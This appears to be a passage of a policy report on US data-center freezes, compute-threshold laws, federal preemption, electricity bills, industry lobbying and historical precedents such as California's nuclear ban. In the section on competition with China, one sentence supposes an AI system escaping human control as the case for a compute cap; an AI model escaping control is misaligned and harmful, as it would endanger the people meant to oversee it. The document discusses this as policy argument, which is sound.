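None of these had become a statute by December, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law without Congress. Federal pressure can still change state law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. That law did not concern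 training compute, but a state with a compute threshold could face the same pressure.

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national threshold at 10^26 operations. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California and New York.

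The November elections have changed the bill's direction. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, and Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic author, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as one of a series of setbacks for the industry's campaign for a single national standard.

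Both versions of the bill keep a compute threshold, so preemption might move the 10^26 figure into federal law rather than abolish it. A state that enacted a compute cap could plausibly keep it under Trahan's rewrite, since a cap is stricter than a duty to report. Trump could still veto the bill. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors of this bill, S. 4214 and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will have to reintroduce them.

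### Whether preemption reaches local zoning

Most federal attempts to preempt AI laws leave local data-center bans alone. Executive Order 14365 directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress but not to propose overriding state laws on data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A town ordinance that limits a building's electricity demand is also hard to describe as a law about AI.

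The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 may have been an exception. Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group that opposed it, interprets the House version as overriding state and local restrictions on data centers while preserving laws that encouraged building them. The Senate vote removed the ban before a court could rule on this interpretation.

Some Republicans in Congress have since tried to protect local control. In August, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), which would stop the federal government from overriding state and local zoning for data centers outside federal land. The bill was referred to a committee, and FastDemocracy's *HR 10119* (2026) shows no further progress. Barrett lost his seat in November. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania proposed limiting companies'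 ability to sue towns that reject data centers, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). His bill would also deny federal tax incentives to developers who do not sign a binding agreement to benefit the community.

Congress could still override local bans. Experts cited by the law firm Bracewell (2026), including one of its own lawyers, see precedents in federal fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. Federal law already lets an approved interstate pipeline go through a town that objects. A similar law for data centers looks unlikely in the next two years because members of both parties in Congress have been trying to appear on the side of the towns.

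Courts might strike down some restrictions. Mondaq's *State Regulation of Data Centers* lists several possible grounds, including the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce and the Federal Power Act, which gives the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale electricity. Texas has more freedom than most states to pause grid connections because its main grid is largely separate from neighboring grids and mostly outside that federal authority.

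### Many local freezes and a few compute rules

Many different officials control local freezes, so a president or governor who opposes the freezes cannot end them all with one signature. If 20 towns in a region each had a freeze, and each town had an independent 30 percent chance of dropping it in a given year, the chance that all 20 would drop it in the same year would be about 3.5 in 100 billion.

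A developer needs only one site. If each of 20 towns independently has a 30 percent chance of dropping its freeze, the chance that at least one does is about 99.9 percent, and on average six would. Local freezes can therefore remain common for years without keeping a determined company out of the region. In practice, the towns aren't fully independent. A state legislature could end all 20 freezes together by overriding local zoning, as could a court ruling on the state law that they all rely on.

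A developer can avoid a local construction freeze by building in another town, but it cannot avoid California's compute law that way, because the law applies to its models wherever it puts its chips. However, there are so few compute rules that each repeal matters much more. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal reporting requirement ended nationwide, and California had no replacement in force for almost a year.

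How easily a measure can be ended seems to depend at least as much on its legal form as on its subject. Trump could revoke Biden's order alone because Biden had issued it alone, and Abbott's office could end his permit pause for the same reason. Repealing SB 53 would take a majority in the California legislature and the governor's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Hochul's freeze is easier to end than the reporting duties in the RAISE Act, although far more New Yorkers have probably heard of the freeze.

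No statute on either issue has yet survived a hostile successor to the executive who signed it. SB 53 will come under a new governor for the first time in January, when Newsom leaves office. A freeze may expire before a successor takes office. If New Mexico's legislature passes an 18-month moratorium in 2027, it will expire around the end of 2028, about two years before Haaland's first term ends. Supporters would have to win another vote to extend it, even with Haaland, who championed it, still in office.

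## Energy policy, industry spending and the labs' own calls to slow down

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, a month after voters favored tighter limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures. The law should help companies build more data centers by speeding up federal approval of power plants, power lines and pipelines. It also directs regulators to make new data centers pay for the electricity demand they add or build their own supply, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Many supporters of a construction freeze are worried about their electricity bills, and the law is meant to give them relief without stopping construction.

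### Faster permits in exchange for payment

The administration started with the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. According to Latitude Media, an energy news site, the pledge has no enforcement mechanism, although several utilities have binding rates with similar terms. In June federal regulators agreed to let large power users connect to the grid more quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Federal regulators back Trump's plan to speed power* (2026).

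The new law makes part of the pledge legally binding. Its cost rules cover data centers that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, and S. 4214, the federal freeze bill, uses the same threshold. The freeze bill would ban the 40-megawatt hall in the earlier training example, but a company could build it under the new law if it paid for the hall's power.

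In *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, Edwards (2026) reports an estimate that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. States could use the money to lower other customers' rates. The estimate comes from the consultancy Grid Strategies, by way of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who helped write the law.

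The law also makes projects harder to stop. It shortens the time for challenging them on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and reduces the courts' power to block construction. According to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026), the law makes it harder for an administration to withdraw permits. A future president who opposed data centers would therefore have more difficulty stopping the power lines and pipelines that serve them.

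These changes mostly concern federal reviews and permits, so local zoning limits will probably remain in force. More than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers by the fall, according to Heatmap figures in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

### Energy abundance in both parties

Energy abundance has support in both parties, but Democrats are divided over it. The Senate passed the law 62 to 33, with 15 members of the Democratic caucus in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it, but most voted against it. Blum reports that any version would have been less likely to pass in 2027, when Democrats control the House.

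Republicans mostly present the law as a source of cheap power and economic growth. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it would save the average household hundreds of dollars a year, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, the Democrats who wrote the law, emphasize that data centers will pay for their power. Clean-energy companies support the law because wind and solar farms need new transmission lines, which are hard to get permits for.

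Heinrich also argues against a freeze, saying that a moratorium would only send data centers to "the places with the lowest standards", according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. He expects those to be the communities least able to resist. That is a serious objection to a freeze in one town or state, but under a national freeze, companies that wanted to build would have to go abroad.

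Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would consider pushing for a moratorium if Congress could not pass federal guardrails. Congress has now passed some, which may make him less likely to support a freeze, although he could decide they are too weak.

Supporters of a freeze were already dissatisfied with narrower legislation. In September the House passed a bill meant to make data centers pay for their energy needs, according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch's policy director said of an earlier ratepayer bill, "This is not it", according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, said the permitting law would bring "a flood of natural gas for data centers". He and Oregon's other senator,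 Ron Wyden, sought an amendment to ban data centers on public lands, according to HeadTopics' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*.

Voting against the law carried a political risk. After 25 senators opposed advancing it in November, Newsweek published their names under the headline *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). Some opponents were concerned about pollution or the rights of Native American tribes, but the headline omitted those reasons. A party that offers relief on energy bills can make its opponents look as though they are protecting technology companies.

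### How much data centers add to household bills

Politicians from both parties blame data centers for rising costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Abigail Spanberger, then Virginia's Democratic governor-elect, promising to make them "pay their own way", and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warning that ordinary people would end up paying. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to protect residential customers from those costs. The evidence supports blaming data centers in some regions and recent years, but not for the country as a whole before 2025.

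New demand can lower electricity prices because much of a power system's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the network costs customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers buy another 1 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing network can carry it, the network cost falls to 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on equipment to serve them, it rises to 10.9 cents. The dispute over data centers and electricity prices is mostly about which case describes the grid today.

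*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford 2026), the most careful national study, estimated that a 10 percent increase in a state's data-center capacity reduced average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160 percent, and by the study's estimate, that growth lowered rates by 6 percent.

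Simply comparing electricity prices in states with more and fewer data centers could mislead, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway that federal planners drew through each state in 1947. That length helps predict where data centers went, but it should otherwise affect today's electricity prices only through population and economic activity, which the researchers controlled for.

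One weakness of the method is that highways may also attract warehouses and factories, whose electricity use could lower rates in the same way. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centers are, though a test designed for weak predictors still rejected a price increase. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research group that Latitude Media describes as utility-owned, and utilities benefit from selling more power.

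The more important limitation is that the data end in 2024, just before prices jumped in PJM, the grid that serves the District of Columbia and 13 states in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions, usually three years ahead, to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, according to New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It was $325 in the latest auction and would have been higher without a temporary cap.

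PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive, an energy trade publication. These figures include proposed data centers, so households may be paying to have power ready for some that never open.

Some households are already paying more because of the auction. Supply rates in the Chicago area rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, adding roughly $100 to $200 a year for most residential customers, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a group that advises energy regulators. Data centers accounted for $9.3 billion, or about two-thirds, of that year's $14 billion auction cost, according to NRDC's *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns*. If they caused the same share of Chicago's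 increase, they added about $65 to $130 a year, or $6 to $11 a month.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled how announced projects could affect bills in Texas, assuming that 371 projects would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, with a range of 1.28 to 2.26 cents across different weather years. Companies may not build everything they announce, and the average increase over a full year could be smaller because the model covers the season when demand peaks.

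The table converts the main estimates to monthly amounts. The first row is based on a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month at 16 cents each, and the Texas rows are based on the same monthly usage.

| Estimate | Place and period | Effect on a monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | National, 2019–2024 | About $10 lower |
| Regulatory Assistance Project, with NRDC's share for data centers | Chicago area, from June 2025 | About $6–11 higher |
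| Zhou and colleagues, main case | Texas, summer 2030 | About $16 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues, new gas plants beside data centers | Texas, summer 2030 | About $9 higher |
| NRDC, if auction prices reach a higher cap | PJM, through 2033 | About $70 higher |

The $70 projection from NRDC, an environmental advocacy group, assumes that auction prices will rise to a higher limit and appears to cover total capacity costs, so it is closer to a warning than a forecast.

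Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers University, answers "Mostly Not. Yet." A Georgia Tech working paper in E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found a small average increase in some counties after the first data center arrived. The consultancy Charles River Associates found no general effect except in parts of PJM, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*.

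The industry prefers to cite older data. DelBianco (2025), who heads the technology trade group NetChoice, wrote that a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study had debunked the claim that data centers were responsible for rising electricity prices. That study covered 2019 to 2024. In *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a March presentation, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley and the Brattle Group warned that "the past may not be a prelude" and gave PJM as the example.

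Even in PJM, much of a household's bill has nothing to do with data centers. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's charitable arm, describes large costs from storms, wildfires and aging equipment. Repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost the average Central Maine Power customer about $20 a month, more than most of the estimates for data centers.

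### What lower bills would do to a freeze

A company can pay for all of its grid connections and still raise its neighbors' bills. In the Texas model, only 32 percent of the increase comes from transmission charges. The other 68 percent comes from higher wholesale prices, because data centers compete with everyone else for the same electricity. If companies covered the whole transmission charge, the monthly increase would fall from $16 to about $11.

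Companies could do more by adding electricity supply. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell to about $9. But gas plants pollute the surrounding neighborhood, and in polls voters were much less favorable to data centers that run on fossil fuels.

Joseph Bowring, who runs PJM's market monitor, says companies cannot keep their White House pledge under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer raises the price for everyone. The new federal law may force changes like these, but regulators have not yet written the details.

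Bills in PJM states are unlikely to fall soon, because the latest auction set capacity costs for the year ending in May 2029, according to NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*. Voters there will probably still be paying high capacity charges during the November 2028 presidential election, which would help a candidate who wanted a freeze.

If bills did fall, the most widely shared reason for supporting a freeze would disappear. People near proposed sites would still object to noise, water use and secret negotiations, but a household 50 miles away would have little reason to care. In the forced-choice polls, most supporters of a moratorium switched to consumer protection, which suggests that support could fall substantially.

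Voters judge the total bill, however, so a mild winter or cheap natural gas could weaken support for a freeze even if data centers were adding more to household bills than before. Opponents of a freeze also take a risk when they promise lower bills, because voters can check whether their bills fell. Trump said the law would cut the typical household's delivery bill by at least $400 a year.

A freeze could raise bills if it came after utilities had built for the expected demand. In the example above, suppose the utility had already added equipment costing $200 million a year when a freeze stopped the data centers. It would have to recover $1.2 billion from the original 10 billion kilowatt-hours, raising the network charge from 10 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Latitude Media reports that EPRI's researchers describe the same danger if an AI bubble bursts. This argument will be more useful to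 opponents the later a freeze comes.

The case for a compute cap does not depend on electricity bills, because its supporters are worried about control of AI. A government could also pursue energy abundance while keeping a cap, since power plants and data centers could serve users of existing models. But the cap gains no support from public anger when electricity bills rise.

### Unions, utilities and towns

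Construction unions generally favor data centers because they provide steady work and good wages, according to TechRadar. Blum reports that unions joined industry groups in praising the permitting law. S. 4214 includes a provision that is meant to appeal to unions by requiring union jobs at any data center built after the freeze ends. But union members would lose work immediately and gain it only if Congress met the bill's other conditions.

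Given this, it looks odd that the International Union of Operating Engineers sponsored the New Jersey poll that found majority support for a halt. Friedman doesn't say why the union sponsored it. But the halt described in the poll question would last only until the state built more power plants, and the union's members could work on those and then on the data centers. The sponsorship is therefore weak evidence that the union wanted fewer data centers.

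Utilities have a financial reason to oppose a freeze. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain that state regulators let investor-owned utilities earn a set rate of return on the value of their equipment. At an illustrative 8 percent return, $1 billion of new lines and substations would earn $80 million a year before depreciation. These utilities asked regulators for a record $18 billion in rate increases in 2025, although much of that was for replacing old equipment and preparing for extreme weather.

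The same incentive can put utilities in conflict with their customers. Latitude Media reports that most utility chief executives now travel with bodyguards. Openly campaigning against a freeze would remind customers that the utility sends their bills, so utilities have reason to let others argue against it publicly.

Data centers appeal to towns because of the tax revenue. Trump wrote on social media that communities would refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", and that accepting them would bring "far lower taxes". The tax argument was influential in Jay and Harwood, which stood to gain from a particular project. It is weaker where the developer receives a tax exemption. Landowners also benefit, but they receive a single large payment when they sell, so they have little reason to keep campaigning afterward.

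Few of these groups have a direct reason to oppose a cap on training compute, because data centers that run finished models can still provide work for electricians and tax revenue for counties. If a cap greatly reduced investment in AI, these groups would eventually notice the effects. At first, though, the opposition would come mainly from a much smaller but very rich coalition of developers, their investors and the companies that sell them chips.

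### Campaign money and lobbying

Data Center Resistance, a group that campaigns against data centers, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 in the 2026 ballot fights. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reported the figure but gave no spending totals for either side and didn't say which organizations count as allies.

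The ratio may be correct, since some of the local campaigns were very small, but it is not established. Checking it would require the campaign-finance reports for each of the 41 local measures. Capital B's article also exaggerates in saying that voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities in every place except Harwood.

If the ratio is roughly right, the industry got very little for its money. It lost nearly every vote, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict for an issue that people are watching closely. The spending may still have discouraged some residents from petitioning for a vote.

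Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favor AI, according to Capital B, which calls it the most any individual has given in one election cycle. Musk has an interest in the issue because his company xAI builds large data centers, but he had many other reasons to support Republicans, so the total can't be counted as spending against data-center limits.

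The figures for California are more informative because the state's legislators decide what happens to SB 53, its compute-threshold law, and would decide on any stricter limit. CalMatters, a news organization, analyzed campaign-finance disclosures and found that Google, Meta and other large technology interests provided at least 20 percent of all contributions to the state's legislative races.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, also spent $300,000 on digital advertisements against Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who supports data centers. Marques lost, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so the advertisements may not have decided the race.

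Companies fought the state compute laws more quietly. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047, and argue for federal rules instead. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after getting many of them it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it, but it isn't clear from his stated reasons how much the lobbying influenced him.

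In 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in initial commitments, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The committee's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A campaign against one legislator can deter others from writing similar bills, and it costs much less than persuading the public that compute thresholds are a mistake.

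In both states, the final law required disclosure but did not ban the release of dangerous models. Companies therefore seem to have opposed compute rules more successfully than local data-center measures. But the governors may have preferred the milder versions anyway, and no one has tested how a compute limit would do on a ballot.

Opponents of data centers have also occasionally won fights that drew little public attention at first. According to *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, a Republican in Congress submitted a bill to exempt data centers from major environmental laws, using a committee that doesn't usually handle the subject. Earthjustice says it and its allies publicized the bill and stopped it. Publicity can work against such an exemption because people already care about data centers, but voters would be harder to alarm about a change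 in how officials count training operations.

### Developers who want a slower pace

By the fall of 2026, some heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, the Los Angeles Times reports. The best-known appeal was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its title resembles that of a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

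Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

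These steps fall far short of a compute cap. An evaluator inside a company can report that a training run looks dangerous, but the company can still choose to continue. Developers who coordinate on pace could in principle agree to a shared limit on compute. A voluntary limit would last only as long as every major developer kept to it, and competitors who agree to hold back their products could face antitrust problems. A legal cap would solve both problems, so a developer that sincerely wants to slow down has some reason to support one.

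The companies have shown little sign of accepting that reasoning. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), but such rules would not necessarily stop any training run. No leading developer appears to have endorsed the pause at 10^25 operations in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They would find that limit especially hard to accept because they have already trained models that exceed it.

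The White House accord of September 29 is even further from a cap. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

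The accord and the ratepayer pledge both let companies show that they are responding to a public concern, and both give legislators a reason to wait before passing a stricter law. Congress took about nine months to turn part of the ratepayer pledge into a statute. It could do the same with outside audits, and companies that had already hired auditors might prefer a law that made their competitors pay for audits too.

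No major AI developer appears to support a construction freeze, not even those that want to slow frontier development. They need data centers to serve customers as well as to train new models, so a freeze would limit their revenue even if they stopped training larger models. According to Latitude Media, Microsoft and Google endorsed a House bill on ratepayer protection, but the Data Center Coalition, their industry's trade group, did not. The largest companies can afford to pay for their power, but smaller builders may find it harder.

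Developers are divided over how fast to train new models but nearly united against a freeze. Business lobbying is usually less successful when companies disagree, so the calls for pacing give advocates of a cap an opening. An executive who has publicly said that AI is advancing too fast would have trouble arguing that no limit is needed, and would more likely argue for a higher threshold, a later date or an international agreement.

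### The argument from competition with China

Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. He also presented the permitting law as a way to compete with China, which he said had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one. Polls suggest that voters are less concerned about competing with China than he is, but it matters more to members of Congress who work on defense and trade.

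The argument against a freeze is that American companies would run short of computing power while Chinese companies kept building. The shortage would develop gradually, because existing data centers would continue to operate and their owners might be able to install better chips if a court decided that this was not "upgrading". S. 4214 addresses part of the problem by banning exports of AI chips and related equipment to countries without comparable laws. But China could still make its own chips, and a company that couldn't build in Ohio might build in a country that passed such a law but enforced it poorly.

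The argument is stronger against a domestic cap, which would take effect immediately. Under the pause at 10^25 operations, an American developer would have to stop the training run in the earlier example on its tenth day. A Chinese developer with the same chips could finish the same run in 96 days and then train a larger model. American companies would keep their existing models but could not legally respond until the new department allowed them to resume.

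The most basic reply from advocates of a cap is that a lead is worth little if the leading country can't control what it builds, because a system that escaped human control would threaten Americans whichever country had trained it. This argument persuades people who think such a loss of control is likely, but someone who considers it remote and worries more about Chinese military power can reasonably conclude the opposite.

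Another reply is that the United States can't credibly ask China to stop while racing ahead itself. A temporary domestic pause might make an agreement easier to reach, but it might also remove China's reason to negotiate, since American developers would already have stopped. A cap that took effect only when China accepted one would avoid this problem, but it would let China block any American limit.

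Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who responded to the September AP-NORC poll, rejected the argument about China on moral grounds. She told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why China's progress should keep Americans from being "more humane about it". Her answer shows why a warning about China may not persuade voters, but it wouldn't satisfy a senator who has to decide what to do if China doesn't stop.

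The outside evaluators Amodei proposes don't prevent an American company from staying ahead, so a developer can accept his proposals and still oppose a domestic compute cap until other countries join. Casar has acknowledged that some people in the industry take that position on his bill. Those people could support an international limit in principle for years without ever having to accept one at home.

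## Earlier freezes and numerical limits, and how long they lasted

Most data-center freezes and compute rules are too new to show how long they can last, but governments have stopped construction and set technical limits before. California has barred new nuclear power plants for half a century. Congress banned most offshore drilling for 26 years, then let the ban lapse. Singapore and Ireland have each restricted new data centers for several years. Two Cold War nuclear-weapons cases are more like a compute cap, because they concerned a danger that few people had experienced and that rival countries would have had to limit together.

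### California's ban on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California's legislature barred the state energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose of high-level waste, which is mainly spent reactor fuel. The commission has never found that such a method exists, so the ban is still law, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026).

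Residents could see the reactors, and waste was piling up in pools of water beside them. Utilities had built the pools for short-term storage because they expected to reprocess the fuel. Legislators worried that the pools would fill up and force reactors to shut down.

The ban was the milder of two proposals. Proposition 15, on the June 1976 ballot, would have required California to judge for itself whether a disposal method was safe. Legislators passed the ban as an alternative, to take effect only if the proposition failed. Voters rejected Proposition 15, so the ban took effect.

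Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the federal government sole control of nuclear safety, preempted the ban. A district judge agreed, but an appeals court did not, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the ban stand in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

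Under the ruling, the federal government decides whether a nuclear plant is safe, while a state decides whether the plant is needed, where it can be built and what customers pay for its power. A state ban based on safety would have been invalid, but California said its reason was economic, because nobody could estimate the cost of waste until the federal government chose a disposal method. A legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related".

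The utilities had some reason to doubt the state's economic rationale. Proposition 15 had warned of harm to California's land and people, and the ban does not mention the cost of any disposal method. But the justices declined to search for the state's true motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and California could have refused each plant on economic grounds anyway. They also found no conflict with federal licensing, since a license allows a utility to build a reactor but doesn't require it to.

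The ruling suggests that a state should justify a data-center freeze on the basis of electricity costs, grid capacity and land use, which states have traditionally regulated. If Congress took over AI safety as completely as it took over nuclear safety, a state freeze based on the dangers of superintelligence could fail in court. A freeze based on power bills might survive, even if its sponsors cared mainly about superintelligence. A state compute cap would be harder to defend because it has no obvious economic purpose.

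The comparison is limited because the Atomic Energy Act expressly preserves state authority over electricity, and no federal statute yet divides authority over AI in that way. If Congress gave companies a right to build data centers, that right would override a state freeze whatever the state's reason. S. 4214 would be federal law, so the ruling doesn't affect it.

A freeze based on electricity costs also has a political weakness that California's ban lacked, because a data-center developer can offer to pay for its own power. No utility could solve the waste problem with money, since the solution had to come from the federal government.

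Opponents have repeatedly tried to lift California's nuclear ban. Legislators tried to repeal it entirely as early as 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. AB 305, which would have amended the ban, failed in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025). The Daily Journal's *Is California ready to revisit nuclear?* (2026) described how rising electricity demand and an oil shock brought the ban more scrutiny weeks later.

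The most recent attempt, AB 2647, would have exempted reactors with federally licensed designs. It became a bill to study nuclear power days before its first committee hearing, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). Its later supporters included construction unions and Southern California Edison, one of the companies that had sued in 1978. Governor Newsom signed the study bill on September 30, according to Newsroom America (2026).

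The ban may have lasted partly because few companies wanted to build reactors. Ralph Cavanagh, formerly of the Natural Resources Defense Council, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no California utility or power producer had had "the slightest interest" in more of such an expensive and inflexible technology. Cavanagh is not a neutral witness, since he worked on the brief defending the ban in 1983. But the district court found in 1980 that the two utilities would revive their nuclear plans if the ban fell, so the ban probably stopped some plants in its early years and had much less to stop later. From the day it passed, a data-center freeze would face companies that badly want to build.

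The ban didn't apply to certain plants already planned or running. Both reactors at Diablo Canyon started commercial operation after it passed, in 1985 and 1986, and they still produce almost 9 percent of the electricity generated in the state. Legislators voted in 2022 to keep them open for up to five more years. Newsom has left his successor to decide whether to extend their operation to 2045, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Governor Newsom to Pass Baton on Extending Operations at Diablo Canyon* (2026). A construction freeze that spares existing sites can make them harder to close, because the state comes to depend on them.

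### The offshore drilling ban

Congress used the budget to ban most new offshore oil and gas leasing. Starting in 1981, for fiscal year 1982, the annual law funding the Interior Department barred it from spending money on leasing in large parts of the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters. Companies needed a lease from the department to drill, so this was enough to stop new development.

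Coastal residents could easily picture rigs offshore and oil on the beach. Supporters of the ban warned of environmental damage and lost tourism, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Outer Continental Shelf*. Opponents wanted more domestic energy. In October 2005 a House committee approved a plan to let states opt out of the ban and to give those that did a larger share of the royalties.

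The Congressional Research Service reports that President George H.W. Bush added a separate executive ban in 1990 and that President Clinton extended it to 2012. Drilling companies therefore faced two bans, and lifting one would have left the other in place.

Both bans ended within three months in 2008. Gasoline passed $4 a gallon that summer, and President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban in July. Democrats controlled Congress, but the congressional ban depended on a spending bill that Bush could veto, and a veto would have risked a government shutdown. They left the ban out, and it expired on September 30, 2008 (Hagerty, 2010, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*), five weeks before a presidential election.

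Ending the ban could do little to lower prices that year, because new leases take years to produce oil. By the time the ban expired, the price of crude oil had already fallen by nearly a third from its July peak. Legislators also had an alternative that kept the ban in place. One House bill would have shortened many leases from ten years to five, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* (2008). This would have pressed companies to drill on areas they already held. But voters wanted relief from high prices, and a ban on producing oil was easy to attack.

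The yearly deadline made the timing much worse for the ban's supporters. If each renewal had, for example, a 97 percent chance of passing, the chance of winning 26 in a row would be only about 45 percent. Opponents of a permanent law can also try to repeal it every year, but they need a majority and the president's signature, whereas in 2008 opponents of the drilling ban only had to prevent a renewal. A 2006 law that kept companies out of most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico until 2022 had no yearly deadline, and it survived the same price spike.

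The congressional ban did not return after a disaster either. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on April 20, 2010, and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf. The government temporarily halted deepwater drilling, but in May 2011 most of the shelf was free of moratoriums, according to an update of *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2011). The spill was on television for months and its cause was widely known, so the lack of a lasting ban is discouraging for advocates of a compute cap who expect an AI accident to bring lasting limits.

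### Data-center pauses in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore's government told the industry in 2019 it was temporarily pausing data-center growth. It cited the centers' heavy use of land, water and energy, according to the country's Economic Development Board. Companies could not start new data centers but finished some existing projects and expansions, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres*.

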